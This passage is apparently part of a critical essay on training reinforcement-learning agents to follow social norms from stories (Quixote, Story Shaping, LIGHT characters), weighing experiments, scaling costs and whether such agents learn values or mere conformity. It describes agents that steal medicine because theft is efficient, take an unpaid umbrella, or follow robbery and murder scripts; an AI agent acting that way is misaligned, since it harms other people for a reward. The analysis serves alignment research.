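Peng and colleagues recruited 30 people online, most of them unfamiliar with text games, and paid them the equivalent of $15 an hour. Each judge read the goal of a game and two transcripts, one from each agent, and chose the one that showed more common sense "with social norm knowledge". The judges had to explain their choices in writing, and the experimenters discarded answers from people who gave no detailed explanation. This improves on Robbery World, where only Harrison and Riedl judged the results.

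The samples were small. The percentages for *9:05* are consistent with 11 judges, seven of whom preferred the agent with the story, while one preferred the other and three saw no difference. The split was probably eight to one with three ties for *Shopping*, and seven to three with three ties for *See Doctor*. Peng and colleagues report the first two results as statistically significant. But an exact two-sided sign test, which calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven, gives 0.07 for seven to one and 0.04 for eight to one. At least ten people judged every pair of transcripts, so there was probably only one pair per game, and each result may be based on a single run by each agent.

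The judges also said which transcript made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did. Opinions were nearly even. In *9:05*, 36 percent chose the story-trained agent and 45 percent chose the plain one, while the story-trained agent was narrowly ahead in the other two games. People who preferred the plain agent said its shorter route was easier to follow. Peng and colleagues take the close results to mean that their method preserves comprehensibility. That may be right, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only a dozen votes per game.

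A larger problem is that most of the events in these games involve common sense but not social norms. Nobody is wronged if a man skips his shower or pays full price for a shirt. In the sample transcripts for *Shopping*, both agents give money to the staff, and the one with a story also examines the clothes and tries them on. *See Doctor* comes closest to Pharmacy World, since the player has to get medicine. The plain agent averaged 0.70 points, which means that it rarely saw the doctor or picked up a prescription, yet it still got the medicine 19 times out of 20. Skipping those steps might be unwise, but in the sample transcripts that Peng and colleagues reproduce, even the player who takes no prescription buys the medicine rather than stealing it. These experiments therefore never really reproduce the 2016 case, in which an agent stole because it was efficient, and the judges could not assess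 whether a story would have prevented the theft.

### Recognisable thieves and thugs

The second study put characters in a fantasy town built in LIGHT, a research platform for text adventures. The player wins by reaching a meadow and can do many other things on the way. Peng and colleagues wrote a short story for each of four characters:

- The adventurer arms himself at the armory and takes treasure from a dungeon.
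- The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a small sack of gold from the sermon hall.
- The bum does as little as possible and stops only to pocket the donations in the town square.
- The thug goes to the sermon hall and kills a watchmaker who cheated him.

Twenty-nine new participants saw two transcripts, one from an agent trained on a given character's story and one from an agent trained on another character's story. They had to identify which agent was the given character, such as the thief.

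| Character | Right | Wrong | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Adventurer | 63% | 16% | 22% |
| Bum | 65% | 24% | 12% |
| Thug | 73% | 12% | 15% |

All the agents reached the meadow in every test run. This comparison is fairer than the one in the everyday games because both agents had a story, so the judges couldn't just pick the one that did more. It shows that a story's content changes an agent's behaviour in ways that strangers notice. The same reward can lead a character to take a shower or commit murder, depending on what his story describes.

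The recognition rates are respectable and might have been higher with more distinct characters. Three of the four characters take valuables, which probably explains why the thief was the hardest to identify, even though the instructions told judges to choose actions like "steal gold" over actions like "beat dragon" if the character was a thief. The thug, the only one whose story includes an attack, was the easiest. The votes are also not fully independent. The thief's percentages fit 31 votes, but only 29 people took part, so some judges must have voted on the same character more than once.

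These agents are limited to one character each. In *Thespian*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) trained a single agent to play both a thief and an adventurer in LIGHT. The agent receives a learned list of numbers that indicates which character to play. The researchers alternated between the two characters over 10,000 training games, and the finished agent did about as well at each as an agent trained on that character alone. An ordinary agent trained on both sets of rewards tried to collect all of them and failed to tell the characters apart. Cui and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand instead of deriving them from stories, to have more control over the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether one agent could learn multiple roles from stories.

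### Stories written by ChatGPT

In their third study, Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write the stories. For *9:05*, they gave it the description of the first room and asked what the man would do before going to work. In one answer, he showers, gets dressed, checks his wallet and keys, and perhaps has some coffee, which the game doesn't contain. In a story for *Shopping*, the customer goes to a directory listing that doesn't exist in the mall.

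Every agent completed its game despite the missing objects, and the one in *Shopping* tried on the clothes before paying, as its story suggested. For *9:05*, 71 percent of the judges saw more common sense in the agent with ChatGPT's story and 14 percent in the plain agent. For *Shopping*, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. The study had 34 participants. The results from these two games support the claim that a story's author needn't know the agent's world, which was one of the original arguments for learning from stories.

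The runs in LIGHT provide much less evidence about this, because an agent that follows ChatGPT's stories there faces hardly any mismatch. ChatGPT received a description of the whole town, with its rooms, characters and objects, and the prompts told it to name the items each character would use. Its adventurer collects the same eight items as the one in the human-written story, and its thief takes the same gold bars and small sack of gold.

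For these characters, the judges apparently answered the same question about common sense and social norms as in the everyday games. Fifty-seven percent chose the thief and 29 percent chose the plain agent. They presumably thought a thief who steals gold makes more sense than one who walks past it to a meadow. If so, their votes measure how well behaviour fits a role. A high score on this question can't be taken as evidence that an agent behaves well towards others.

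The results also include a thug, preferred by 65 percent, although according to an appendix ChatGPT could not produce a story for one because it was not allowed to talk about violence. ChatGPT did write a story for the bum, who is missing from the results. The row may be mislabeled, but it is hard to know from the published results what those judges read.

### Rewards written by language models

*Dialogue Shaping* (Zhou, Peng and Riedl, 2023) sets up a conversation between two ChatGPT sessions, one playing the hero of a text game and the other a character who knows the game. The hero asks how to kill a dragon and learns that he needs a sword, which is in the artillery room. ChatGPT then turns these hints into a graph. As in Story Shaping, a separate reinforcement learning agent earns bonuses for making its own graph resemble ChatGPT's.

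Zhou and colleagues compared this agent with one that was rewarded only for winning. In the first of their three games, the agent with the hints reached the best policy after about 10,000 training steps, though its performance dropped temporarily later on. The other agent needed about 90,000 steps. The agent with the hints was also faster in the other two games. The gain is large but not very surprising, since the researchers had typed the map and the way to kill the dragon into the second session's instructions, while the other agent had to discover both by itself.

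The sword is necessary for winning, so a reward for picking it up helps the agent find a policy that is already best under the game's own rewards. But the shower in *9:05* is unnecessary, and an agent takes it only because the bonus has changed which policy is best. Most recent work with model-written rewards uses them as in the sword example, to help agents find policies that the task already favours.

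In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model turns a short story into code for a reward function, which is used to train an agent that builds levels for a two-dimensional game. The agent creates a setting for the story but does not have to act among its characters. The system searches for the reward function whose trained agent scores best on a separate measure of success. Harrison and Riedl did a similar search by hand, trying base rewards until one worked. Performance improved by 415 percent with one language model and 40 percent with another, depending on how well each model could already do the task without examples.

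*ARM-FM* (2025) is closer to Quixote in form. A language model converts a task description into a reward machine, a diagram of stages in which the agent earns a reward for each sub-goal, such as collecting a key or opening a door. The agent's place in the machine serves the same purpose as its place in Quixote's trajectory tree. But in a reward machine the agent can return to an earlier stage, and two histories can lead to the same stage, while Quixote's tree needs a new node for every history. Each stage also has a description in words, which the agent receives as a list of numbers. The agent can therefore reuse a skill when a similar sub-goal comes up elsewhere, whereas a Quixote agent starts afresh at every node.

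Other systems use a simple sequence of sub-goals. In *Words as Beacons* (2024), a language model is given the starting state and writes a list of sub-goals for the agent to complete one at a time. In *STO-RL* (2026), ChatGPT 5.0 writes ordered sub-tasks for four navigation problems. One is a 4-by-12 grid where the agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off the cliff between them. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier model-written rewards for treating a task as a single whole, and divides the task into short stages with guidance for each. Harrison and Riedl gave much the same reason for rewarding one plot event at a time.

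These systems deal with keys, cliffs and game levels, and they test whether an agent finishes a task or learns it quickly, not its social conduct. Research that does test social conduct tends not to get its rewards from stories. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), two reinforcement learning agents play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle have to negotiate who goes first. One agent is rewarded only for the task. The other also earns rewards for being predictable, for considering the other side's interests and for recognising which side has the advantage. Only this second agent coordinated well. But the researchers had worked out these three principles themselves and built them into the reward, which is the kind of manual work that stories were supposed to replace.

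In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tested Riedl and Harrison's other approach in three text games. This approach replaces the plot with a classifier trained on a children's comic to tell normal behaviour from abnormal.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses text games with labels for a player's ethical violations. It reduced violations by adjusting a trained agent's choices during play, without changing the agent itself. The method uses no story rewards, but the games would be a good test for an agent that had learned from stories. They contain opportunities to do wrong, and the labels don't depend on the training story, so an agent couldn't score well just by repeating the behavior in that story.

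## What it would take to scale up

Harrison and Riedl trained Quixote agents for two situations, but a robot that runs errands for a household would meet hundreds. Published figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to cover them, and by that estimate the stories would cost less than the rest of the work.

### A thousand situations

In the early 2010s, Li paid between $0.60 and $1 per story, and in his experience 60 to 80 stories were enough for a plot graph of 40 to 50 events. At those rates, the stories for one graph cost about $36 to $80, and those for a thousand everyday situations would cost $36,000 to $80,000. Peng and colleagues later paid their judges $15 an hour. At that wage, a story that takes six minutes to write would cost $1.50, and the stories for a thousand graphs would cost $90,000 to $120,000, which many research groups could afford.

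These sums leave out the researchers' own work. Someone has to describe each situation, which takes some prior knowledge of it, as Li acknowledges. They also have to give the characters names and roles, correct the storytellers' slips and reject unusable stories. If this takes two minutes per story, 60,000 to 80,000 stories would take 2,000 to 2,700 hours, or more than a year of one person's working time. Someone also has to check the clusters. The robbery stories contain about 700 sentences, so a thousand situations of that size would mean checking 700,000.

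Some situations would also need more stories than others. In Li's collections, fewer than 3 percent of the sentences about a fast-food restaurant belonged to no event, compared with 42 percent for making coffee and almost 50 percent for a marriage proposal. He had fewer than 40 stories for each of the last two and thought more would probably help.

Riedl came to regard such collections as a bottleneck. In a later talk, which the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics* summarises, he said that a curated corpus, a set of texts chosen for their shared topic, is useful but difficult to create. He had already told Science Friday that his group was working towards a big-data approach restricted to stories. But in stories from the internet, the next event is not always the next thing that happened, a problem that Li's instructions to his storytellers had largely removed.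 A program that learns from internet stories therefore gets few clear examples of any particular order of events.

In the same talk, Riedl said that different cultures will need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what a machine sees, reads and learns. For the robbery, the people who took a small job on Mechanical Turk decided, along with Li, who chose which stories to reject. Collecting stories separately for ten cultures would also cost ten times as much.

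### How 60 stories become 350,000 plots

Most of the 350,000 robbery plots differ only in the order of events. If n events can happen in any order, any of the n can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. This gives n × (n − 1) × ⋯ × 1 orders, written n!. The trajectory tree is even larger because it also has nodes for unfinished sequences.

| Unordered events | Possible orders | Nodes below the root | Nodes after merging |
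|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 325 | 31 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 986,409 | 511 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | about 1.3 billion | 4,095 |

Nine completely unordered events would thus produce more plots than the whole robbery graph, although that graph puts many of its events in order.

Harrison and Riedl note that the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Each plot ends at its own node, so 350,000 plots need at least 350,000 nodes. With 97 actions, the agent might have to learn about 34 million Q-values for each state of the simulated bank. The 500,000 training episodes used in Robbery World would be fewer than two per plot, though the agent has to explore essentially every branch.

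A designer could avoid much of this growth by merging nodes that have identical branches below them. This would not change the reward for any plot, because what the agent can earn from a node onwards depends only on those branches. In the toy pharmacy, merging would reduce the 12 nodes below the root to 5. When events can happen in any order, it leaves one node for each set of completed events, as the last column of the table shows. The number of nodes still roughly doubles with each additional unordered event, but this is much slower than the growth of n!.

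Harrison and Riedl instead rely on deleting events that match no action, which left fewer than 3,000 plots even at the lowest threshold. They concede that this isn't "definitive proof", but take it as evidence that the environment's limits will keep the problem manageable in practice.

But the tree shrinks by losing parts of the story, which at the strictest threshold included the police. Harrison and Riedl don't say how many plots remained when they matched events by hand, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from events the simulation couldn't stage and how much from poor matching. Their argument also works best for sparse simulations. Robbery World has only two locations and no courtroom, so some story events have no counterpart in it. A more detailed bank would have counterparts for more of them, and the tree would stay closer to its full size.

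### One world, one training run

Each world needs its own training run. At 200,000 to 500,000 episodes per run, a thousand worlds like the two in the experiments would take 200 to 500 million episodes. That much computing is manageable for worlds this simple. But someone also has to find a base reward for each world, and every value they try requires another full run and another policy to inspect.

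Building the simulated worlds would probably cost far more than collecting the stories. Li discusses The Restaurant Game, an earlier project that learned how restaurant visits unfold by recording people playing in a virtual restaurant. He objects that building such an environment by hand for every domain is "very labor-intensive and unrealistic", and says Scheherazade has the advantage of not needing one.

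Quixote loses that advantage. It can learn a script for a restaurant visit from stories alone, but someone must build a virtual restaurant and label the actions available there before it can train an agent to follow the script. A real restaurant or pharmacy couldn't replace the virtual one, because 200,000 practice errands at one minute each would take 139 days without a break, and the robot would choose most of its early actions at random.

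### Scripts from language models

Language models can now supply scripts much more cheaply than crowd workers. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) describes a procedure very like Scheherazade's, with a model in place of the crowd. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten separate times for the events in an average person's day. They then used a language model to judge which pairs of descriptions referred to the same event, grouped the descriptions accordingly, and put the groups in their most common order. This produces a single sequence, whereas a plot graph can include alternative events and leave the order of some events open. Ten answers from one model are also likely to vary less than ten people's stories.

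Existing web pages are another source. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 351,162 step-by-step procedures from 980,000 pages for $5,717. At that rate, 60 procedures cost about a dollar, compared with at least $36 for 60 of Li's stories. But these are how-to guides, on subjects such as selling a share in an apartment or making glazed nuts. People write guides to things their readers don't know how to do, so they probably rarely cover an ordinary trip to the pharmacy. The researchers also filtered out procedures whose steps can come in any order, which removes some of the variation that a plot graph is meant to capture.

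Chang and colleagues then tested how well models write procedures themselves. Each model received a goal, a list of resources and the required number of steps. Another model checked the procedures for critical failures, which are faults that prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. It found none in 68 percent of GPT-5's procedures, 64 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 56 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One faulty procedure for selling a share in an apartment left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. The judging model agreed with the majority of human annotators only about 80 percent of the time, so these percentages are approximate. The models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

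For GPT-5, each additional step reduced the odds of a procedure without a critical failure by about 15 percent, so the odds for a 15-step procedure are less than a fifth of those for a 5-step one. A person would still need to check long scripts, but this is much less work than collecting 60 stories and sorting their sentences.

The test is also too lenient for Quixote's purpose. A pharmacy procedure that skipped the queue would probably pass, because the customer would still get the medicine. An easily produced script also doesn't settle Riedl's question about who decides what a machine reads. With a language model, the company that selects its training text makes much of that decision.

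### Better matching

Language models also offer a better way to connect events with actions. In *ARM-FM*, the model that writes the stages of a task also writes the code that detects when each event has happened. A second model criticises the draft, and a person can optionally correct it. This method would suit an event such as "John sees Sally", which matched no sensible action in Robbery World. The code could check whether both characters were inside the bank, so John wouldn't have to show a gun to complete the event.

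However, the reward in *ARM-FM* is meant to preserve the best policy for the original task, which for the robot in the pharmacy may be theft. Someone would still have to add story rewards large enough to change that policy.

Matching commands to a simulator remains a source of errors. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o on 52 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The model averaged 2.09 execution errors per task, mainly because it wrote commands with the right meaning that the simulator didn't accept. For example, the simulator accepted "touch the tap" but not "open the tap". When the model worked in smaller steps and revised its commands after feedback, the average fell to 1.08.

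A more recent system, *ReCAPA* (2026), reached 84 percent execution success and 77 percent task success when it planned action sequences for BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household tasks. This is far beyond what Harrison and Riedl showed with word vectors, but the system still failed nearly a quarter of the tasks.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) adds a stricter safeguard, in which a language model makes the plan and a formal model of how the world works constrains every action. This can exclude impossible actions but not inappropriate ones. For example, John can show Sally his gun five times without breaking any rule of the simulation, and the robot in Pharmacy World can steal.

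A physical robot would also have to carry out the plan. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where simulated robots perform the movements themselves, *Openpi Comet* (2025) took a close second place and had a validation score of only 0.345 out of 1.

### Choosing and combining scripts

Language models therefore remove most of the cost of the stories and much of the work of matching. People would still have to build the simulated worlds, run the training and choose a base reward. With a large library of scripts, a household robot would also have to recognise which one applied, whereas in each Quixote experiment a person had already chosen the script.

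An early mistake here affects every later step of planning and action, as Lei and Liang (2026) point out in *Generate-then-Rank* about agents that misinterpret instructions. Their method has a model generate several interpretations and learn to rank them, which worked better than just prompting a model for an answer.

Sometimes no script fits the situation. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household tasks that didn't match the scene. In one test, where everything the task required was missing, 38 percent of the objects that Llama 3.3 70B mentioned in its goals did not exist, compared with 1.5 percent under normal conditions. The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the same test was 6 percent. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, some models turned on the shower instead of rejecting the task. A robot with a thousand scripts could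 make the same kind of mistake by following the closest one when it should stop and ask.

People also combine errands, which multiplies plots again. If a trip to the pharmacy and a trip to the post office each have ten events in a fixed order, the two can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!), or 184,756, ways. Merging identical branches would reduce the tree to 120 nodes below the root, one for each combination of progress in the two errands. But each combined task still needs its own training run, and a thousand scripts form 499,500 pairs.

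Scripts that work separately can also conflict when combined. *PlanU* (2025) includes a task in which an agent has to fetch milk and chips and then watch television. If it picks up both items first, it has no free hand to turn on the television. Stories about fetching snacks or watching television are unlikely to mention this problem.

The most promising answer is to reuse skills instead of training on every combination. In one *ARM-FM* experiment, an agent that had trained on two tasks completed a third without further training, because the third consisted of familiar sub-goals. Similarly, a robot might learn to queue at the bank and then use that skill at the pharmacy. But the experiment's sub-goals were tasks such as picking up a blue key, which doesn't depend on other people. Queuing does, and a robot on two errands may have to give up its place in one line to keep its place in another.

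## Values or conformity to typical behaviour

Riedl and Harrison hypothesised that a machine could learn values from stories. Quixote's agent pays for its medicine, but this doesn't show whether it has learned values or only what customers typically do, because either kind of agent would pay in an ordinary pharmacy. They would differ in an unusual situation, such as having to leave one queue to keep a place in another. A robot would choose better there if it knew why people queue. Someone who values fairness can usually work out what to do, but an agent that has only learned typical behaviour can't, because few customers are ever in that position.

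### The case that stories carry values

Riedl told WABE that stories implicitly encode their writers' values, and that a machine able to reverse-engineer those values could have a society's morals built in from the start. The stories his group commissioned give this some support. The group didn't ask the people who described errands to write about good behaviour, yet by his account their characters queued and paid. A camera in a pharmacy would also record people who push in, but storytellers tend to leave them out because they are describing how a visit should go.

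Riedl considered this bias an advantage. On Science Friday he contrasted stories with a society's financial records, which might teach a machine a "super rational" way of making decisions. A reader commenting under Slashdot's *Robots Could Learn Human Values By Reading Stories, Research Suggests* (2016) proposed giving the machine court documents and hard news instead, so that it learns from what people do and not from what they say they do. Riedl's position is more convincing for an agent that is supposed to learn manners, because court documents would mostly teach it about disputes and crimes.

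He also argued that children learn manners in much the same way. According to Discover, he sees stories as "proxy experiences" that teach children how to behave, and thinks they could do the same for a machine that has no childhood. On Science Friday, he gave the example of *Peppa Pig*, a cartoon his two-year-old son loved. In each episode Peppa does something new, such as visiting a ski slope, and viewers learn what to expect there and usually see a right and a wrong choice. Parents teach children to take turns before the children understand fairness, so it would be odd to dismiss a robot's manners just because they began as imitation.

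A child who watches *Peppa Pig* starts by imitating, but can also ask why a choice was wrong and knows how it feels when someone pushes in. The 2016 Quixote agent learned only by imitation. Its errand stories contained no wrong choices, and it had nobody to ask and no experience of being pushed aside.

The most important argument in practice is that an agent can avoid harm without a definition of harm. In the talk that the National Academies summarise, Riedl objected that Asimov's laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people without defining harm. It is unclear, for instance, whether psychological harm counts. An agent that follows custom doesn't need the definition, because many customs exist to reduce conflict between people. A robot that queues avoids angering the other customers even though nothing in its program refers to anger. Riedl therefore expected agents that act according to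 social values to "naturally avoid" harming people. This is a good argument, but it works equally well if the robot merely conforms, because the other customers benefit from its waiting either way.

In the same talk, Riedl distinguished a strong and a weak form of value alignment. Strong alignment means preventing robots from ever harming people, intentionally or not, which he thought nearly impossible. Weak alignment means building systems that share our values and behave in ways that conform to them, which he thought more reasonable. This was something of a retreat, since he and Harrison had written in the abstract of the first Quixote paper (reproduced in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*) that successful alignment should ensure that a general AI cannot adversely affect humans, even unintentionally.

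Even weak alignment requires shared values as well as conforming behaviour. A slide in Riedl's presentation *Automated Story Generation as a Lens for Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* begins with the cultural values encoded in stories, but it lists the machine's tasks as mining social conventions and acting consistently with them.

### "Do not steal"

Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson of "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after reading and emulating its stories. Slashdot quotes the remark from an article by Alison Flood, published in the Guardian on 18 February 2016.

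In reinforcement learning, an agent "prefers" one action to another only in the sense that the action has a higher Q-value. Quixote's agent ranks buying above stealing because buying leads to story rewards, while theft loses a single point like any other off-script action. This preference covers only the events in the stories. Suppose another customer has left an umbrella on the counter, it is raining, and the simulation makes a wet robot move more slowly. The robot takes the umbrella if that saves it more than the point it loses by picking it up. This is also theft, but no story about fetching a prescription mentions umbrellas, so the robot forfeits no story reward by taking one.

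Even if most customers don't think about theft either and pay for medicine out of habit, they usually won't take the umbrella, and they could explain what the two cases have in common.

### The case that Quixote teaches only conformity

Riedl said on Science Friday that an AI should look at all the stories and treat recurring themes as "more important than the ones that are not repeated". This treats how common a behaviour is as a measure of whether it is right, which works as long as people mostly describe decent behaviour. In a town where customers usually bribe the clerk to be served sooner and think nothing of it, storytellers would mention the bribe along with the payment, and both would become plot events that earn a reward.

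A plot graph also doesn't record the reason for a custom, so an agent that learns from it can't tell when the custom has stopped serving its purpose.

| Custom | A reason for it | When the reason calls for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in line | The others came first | The person behind is ill and can't stand much longer |
| Handing over the prescription | The pharmacist has to supply the right drug | The label on the medicine has somebody else's name on it |
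| Paying | The medicine belongs to the pharmacy | The pharmacist forgets to charge for one of two boxes |

An agent could follow the usual plot to the end in each of these cases. It would leave the sick person standing, bring home a stranger's medicine and keep the free box.

The 2016 system falls short of the standard set by Riedl's own account of how machines can get values from stories. He told WABE that the more a robot understands the implications of what it is doing, the better it can avoid hurting people, for example by understanding that cutting in line upsets them. Quixote doesn't represent that upset as a consequence of cutting in line. In his position paper, he wrote that computers will probably need human-level comprehension of narrative to extract values from stories, because stories rarely make them explicit. *Learning Norms from Stories* contains the same observation. Scheherazade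 groups sentences by the similarity of their words, which is far from human-level comprehension.

The same method also produced a bank robber who followed the usual plot and, in the later text games, a thief whom strangers could recognise. This fits Harrison and Riedl's stated assumption that stories define "a space of believable behaviors", which can include a robber's as much as a customer's.

A defender of the values reading can answer that the storytellers weren't recommending robbery, since Li had asked them only how one typically goes. That is true, but it means the moral decision isn't made in the stories. The pharmacy agent buys its medicine because Harrison and Riedl chose buying medicine as the task. If they had asked a crowd how people steal medicine, they would have received plausible stories of burglary. When the host of Science Friday suggested that Riedl was putting his own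 moral values into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would be those of "whomever we choose to tell the stories". But the choice of topic matters at least as much as the choice of storytellers.

### What people do and what they approve of

The psychology paper *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two usually match, as with paying for medicine, which most people do and think one should do.

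Drawing attention to what people commonly do (the descriptive norm) can make behaviour worse when it conflicts with what people approve of (the injunctive norm). *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003) describes an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal the fossilised wood. The researchers left marked pieces of wood along the paths and put up signs. One sign lamented that many past visitors had taken wood, and another asked people not to take any. Visitors stole 7.92 percent of the marked pieces when they saw the first sign and 1.67 percent when they saw the second.

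A storyteller who writes that John waited in line on an errand reports that people do this and, by choosing to include it, suggests that they should. The plot graph does not distinguish between what people do and what they should do. This causes no trouble with paying, which is both common and approved of. But people approve of giving up one's place to someone who is ill and disapprove of theft, and Quixote treats these two rare acts alike because both are missing from the graph.

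Riedl and Harrison's later work fixes part of this. Al Nahian and colleagues used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus never does, so each description comes with a label of approval or disapproval. The classifier was right up to 90 percent of the time on the comic, and 83 and 85 percent of the time on two other collections of text without further training. Al Nahian and colleagues let the agent learn from an ordinary task reward, then had the classifier re-rank its possible actions at every step. Such an agent can rate theft below a step towards the counter and helping someone above it, which in this respect is a large improvement on Quixote.

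Al Nahian and colleagues also claim less, aiming only for what they call normative alignment, a subset of value alignment. They describe it as a form of descriptive ethics for one group. "Normative" here means only that behaviour fits that group's norms. For the *Goofus & Gallant* comic, that group is western society at the time the strips appeared. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) has since made the material available to other researchers, with the permission of the magazine *Highlights*.

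### From "usually" to "ought"

A group's approval doesn't make something right, because the group may be wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, complain that research on value alignment concentrates on alignment and neglects values. They distinguish mimetic alignment, which imitates the values people happen to have, from anchored alignment, which ties a system to ethical principles that have their own justification. Quixote is mimetic because it rewards agents for following plots learned from human stories.

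The same three philosophers develop the objection in a later paper. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that "values" can mean either what people subjectively prefer or principles that one can reasonably defend. No description of what people do or prefer implies, by itself, anything about what they ought to do. In the pharmacy, the argument would have to run like this:

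1. Nearly all storytellers have the customer wait in line.
2. A robot ought to do what nearly all storytellers describe.
3. Therefore the robot ought to wait in line.

The conclusion doesn't follow without line 2, but line 2 is a claim about what ought to happen, and no collection of stories can supply it. It is also false as it stands because, applied to stories about robbery, it implies that the robot ought to demand the money. A defender could restrict it to legitimate errands with fair customs. But then somebody has to judge which errands are legitimate and which customs are fair, and that judgment is a large part of what Riedl and Harrison hoped to get from the stories.

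This objection refutes the idea that Quixote lets a machine learn values from stories without anyone making an ethical judgement. It doesn't count against a designer who has already decided that her robot should be considerate and uses stories to find out what considerate people do in a pharmacy. That is a factual question, and stories are a reasonable place to look for the answer.

Kim and colleagues doubt that better-behaved teachers would solve the problem. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users, but they also point out that unconscious prejudice and favouritism influence well-meaning people who would reject both if they noticed them. For example, storytellers might describe a guard who watches some customers more closely than others, and each might consider it an ordinary detail. Ethicists may be no better as teachers,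 since the studies Kim and colleagues cite found professional philosophers' intuitions as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone's.

They conclude that a system needs independent principles even to evaluate its training data. People with the same biases will have to write those principles, but others can read the principles and argue with them.

Their own proposal uses ethical principles to determine what to check, and observation to help check it. One principle tests whether everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way and still get what they want. Suppose a robot plans to take medicine without paying because this saves time and nobody will stop it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, pharmacies would lock up their stock and the plan would stop working. A machine could learn from observation, or perhaps from stories, whether pharmacies really would do that.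 But applying the test requires knowing the robot's reasons, and a Quixote policy contains only instructions, such as "at the counter, after queueing, hand over the prescription".

Arnold and colleagues also want explicit principles to constrain what a machine learns from observation. Kim and colleagues largely agree, but ask what the machine still learns by observing. If that includes norms, the problem of deriving "ought" from "is" returns for those norms.

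*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes later work by Kasenberg and colleagues, who infer norms from observed behaviour and write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. A rule such as "never leave with medicine before paying" would help the pharmacy robot a good deal, because it would apply on every route, even after the robot had left the script, and a person could check it. But if everyone in town bribes the clerk, the same method could produce the explicit rule "always bribe the clerk before ordering".

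A more radical objection, made in a New Statesman essay (2021), is that people create their value commitments through the choices they make, so observing their behaviour can't reveal exactly what those commitments are. That may well be true of someone choosing between two careers, but it is hard to believe about queueing, since almost any customer could explain the point of it.

### Whether conformity is enough for an errand

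For many purposes, nobody needs to settle whether Quixote teaches values or conformity. People in a pharmacy want the customer in front of them to wait and pay, and rarely care why she does. A robot that behaves like everyone else is also predictable, which is useful in a crowded shop. On this view, the robot doesn't need values as long as the people who build, own and regulate it have them. After Riedl's talk, Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland asked whether the robot or the human should take responsibility when a robot takes medicine without paying. Riedl answered that such questions are why the legal system needs to play a role.

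The Quixote approach only suits tasks whose manners are easy to describe in words, such as a visit to the pharmacy. Wu and Lin doubt that stories are detailed enough for a task like driving. A considerate driver keeps a certain distance and brakes early, but few storytellers would mention either.

A harder case is a wrong custom that nearly everyone follows. In the 1950s, Dockum Drug Store in Wichita, Kansas, refused to let Black customers sit at its lunch counter. If a laboratory had asked the town's residents to describe a visit, most of the stories would have come from white people who sat down and ordered. Any story that mentioned a Black customer would probably have had him buy his food and leave. Quixote would then have rewarded a serving robot for turning him away from the seats. In the summer of 1958, young Black protesters departed from the plot those stories would have taught by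 sitting at the counter, and they kept coming back until the owner gave in.

Labels of approval would have helped little, because many of the same residents approved of the custom. Riedl's plan to collect separate stories for each society would not have helped either, because it would only have reproduced the custom more faithfully. *Learning Norms from Stories* cautions that behaviour outside the norm is not necessarily without value, but a classifier trained on that town's idea of proper conduct would still have marked the sit-in as improper.

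Perhaps nobody should want an errand robot to reform a town on its own judgement. Its designer can refuse to train it on an unjust custom, and a plot graph makes this easier than most methods do, because she can read the graph and delete the custom from it. So conformity can be enough if someone checks the graph for injustice first. But a designer who grew up with an unjust custom may not notice that anything is wrong with it.

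Emergencies are also difficult because the right act can look just like a wrong one. A designer might give the robot a few fixed rules, such as calling for help when someone collapses and never taking anything without paying. Suppose a customer has a severe allergic reaction while the pharmacist is out of the room, and an adrenaline injector is lying on the counter. Most people would think it right to use the injector at once and pay later, but the robot's rule against theft forbids it. To get this right, the robot would have to know why theft is wrong and why that matters less than the customer's life. The designer could add exceptions for adrenaline and any other cases she thought of, but Riedl turned to stories because he thought nobody could complete such a list.

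For a robot with one errand, the sensible compromise is probably to stop and fetch a person. Even a short delay could endanger the allergic customer, but a robot that decides for itself when an emergency justifies taking medicine could make worse and more frequent mistakes.

### A comparison with language models

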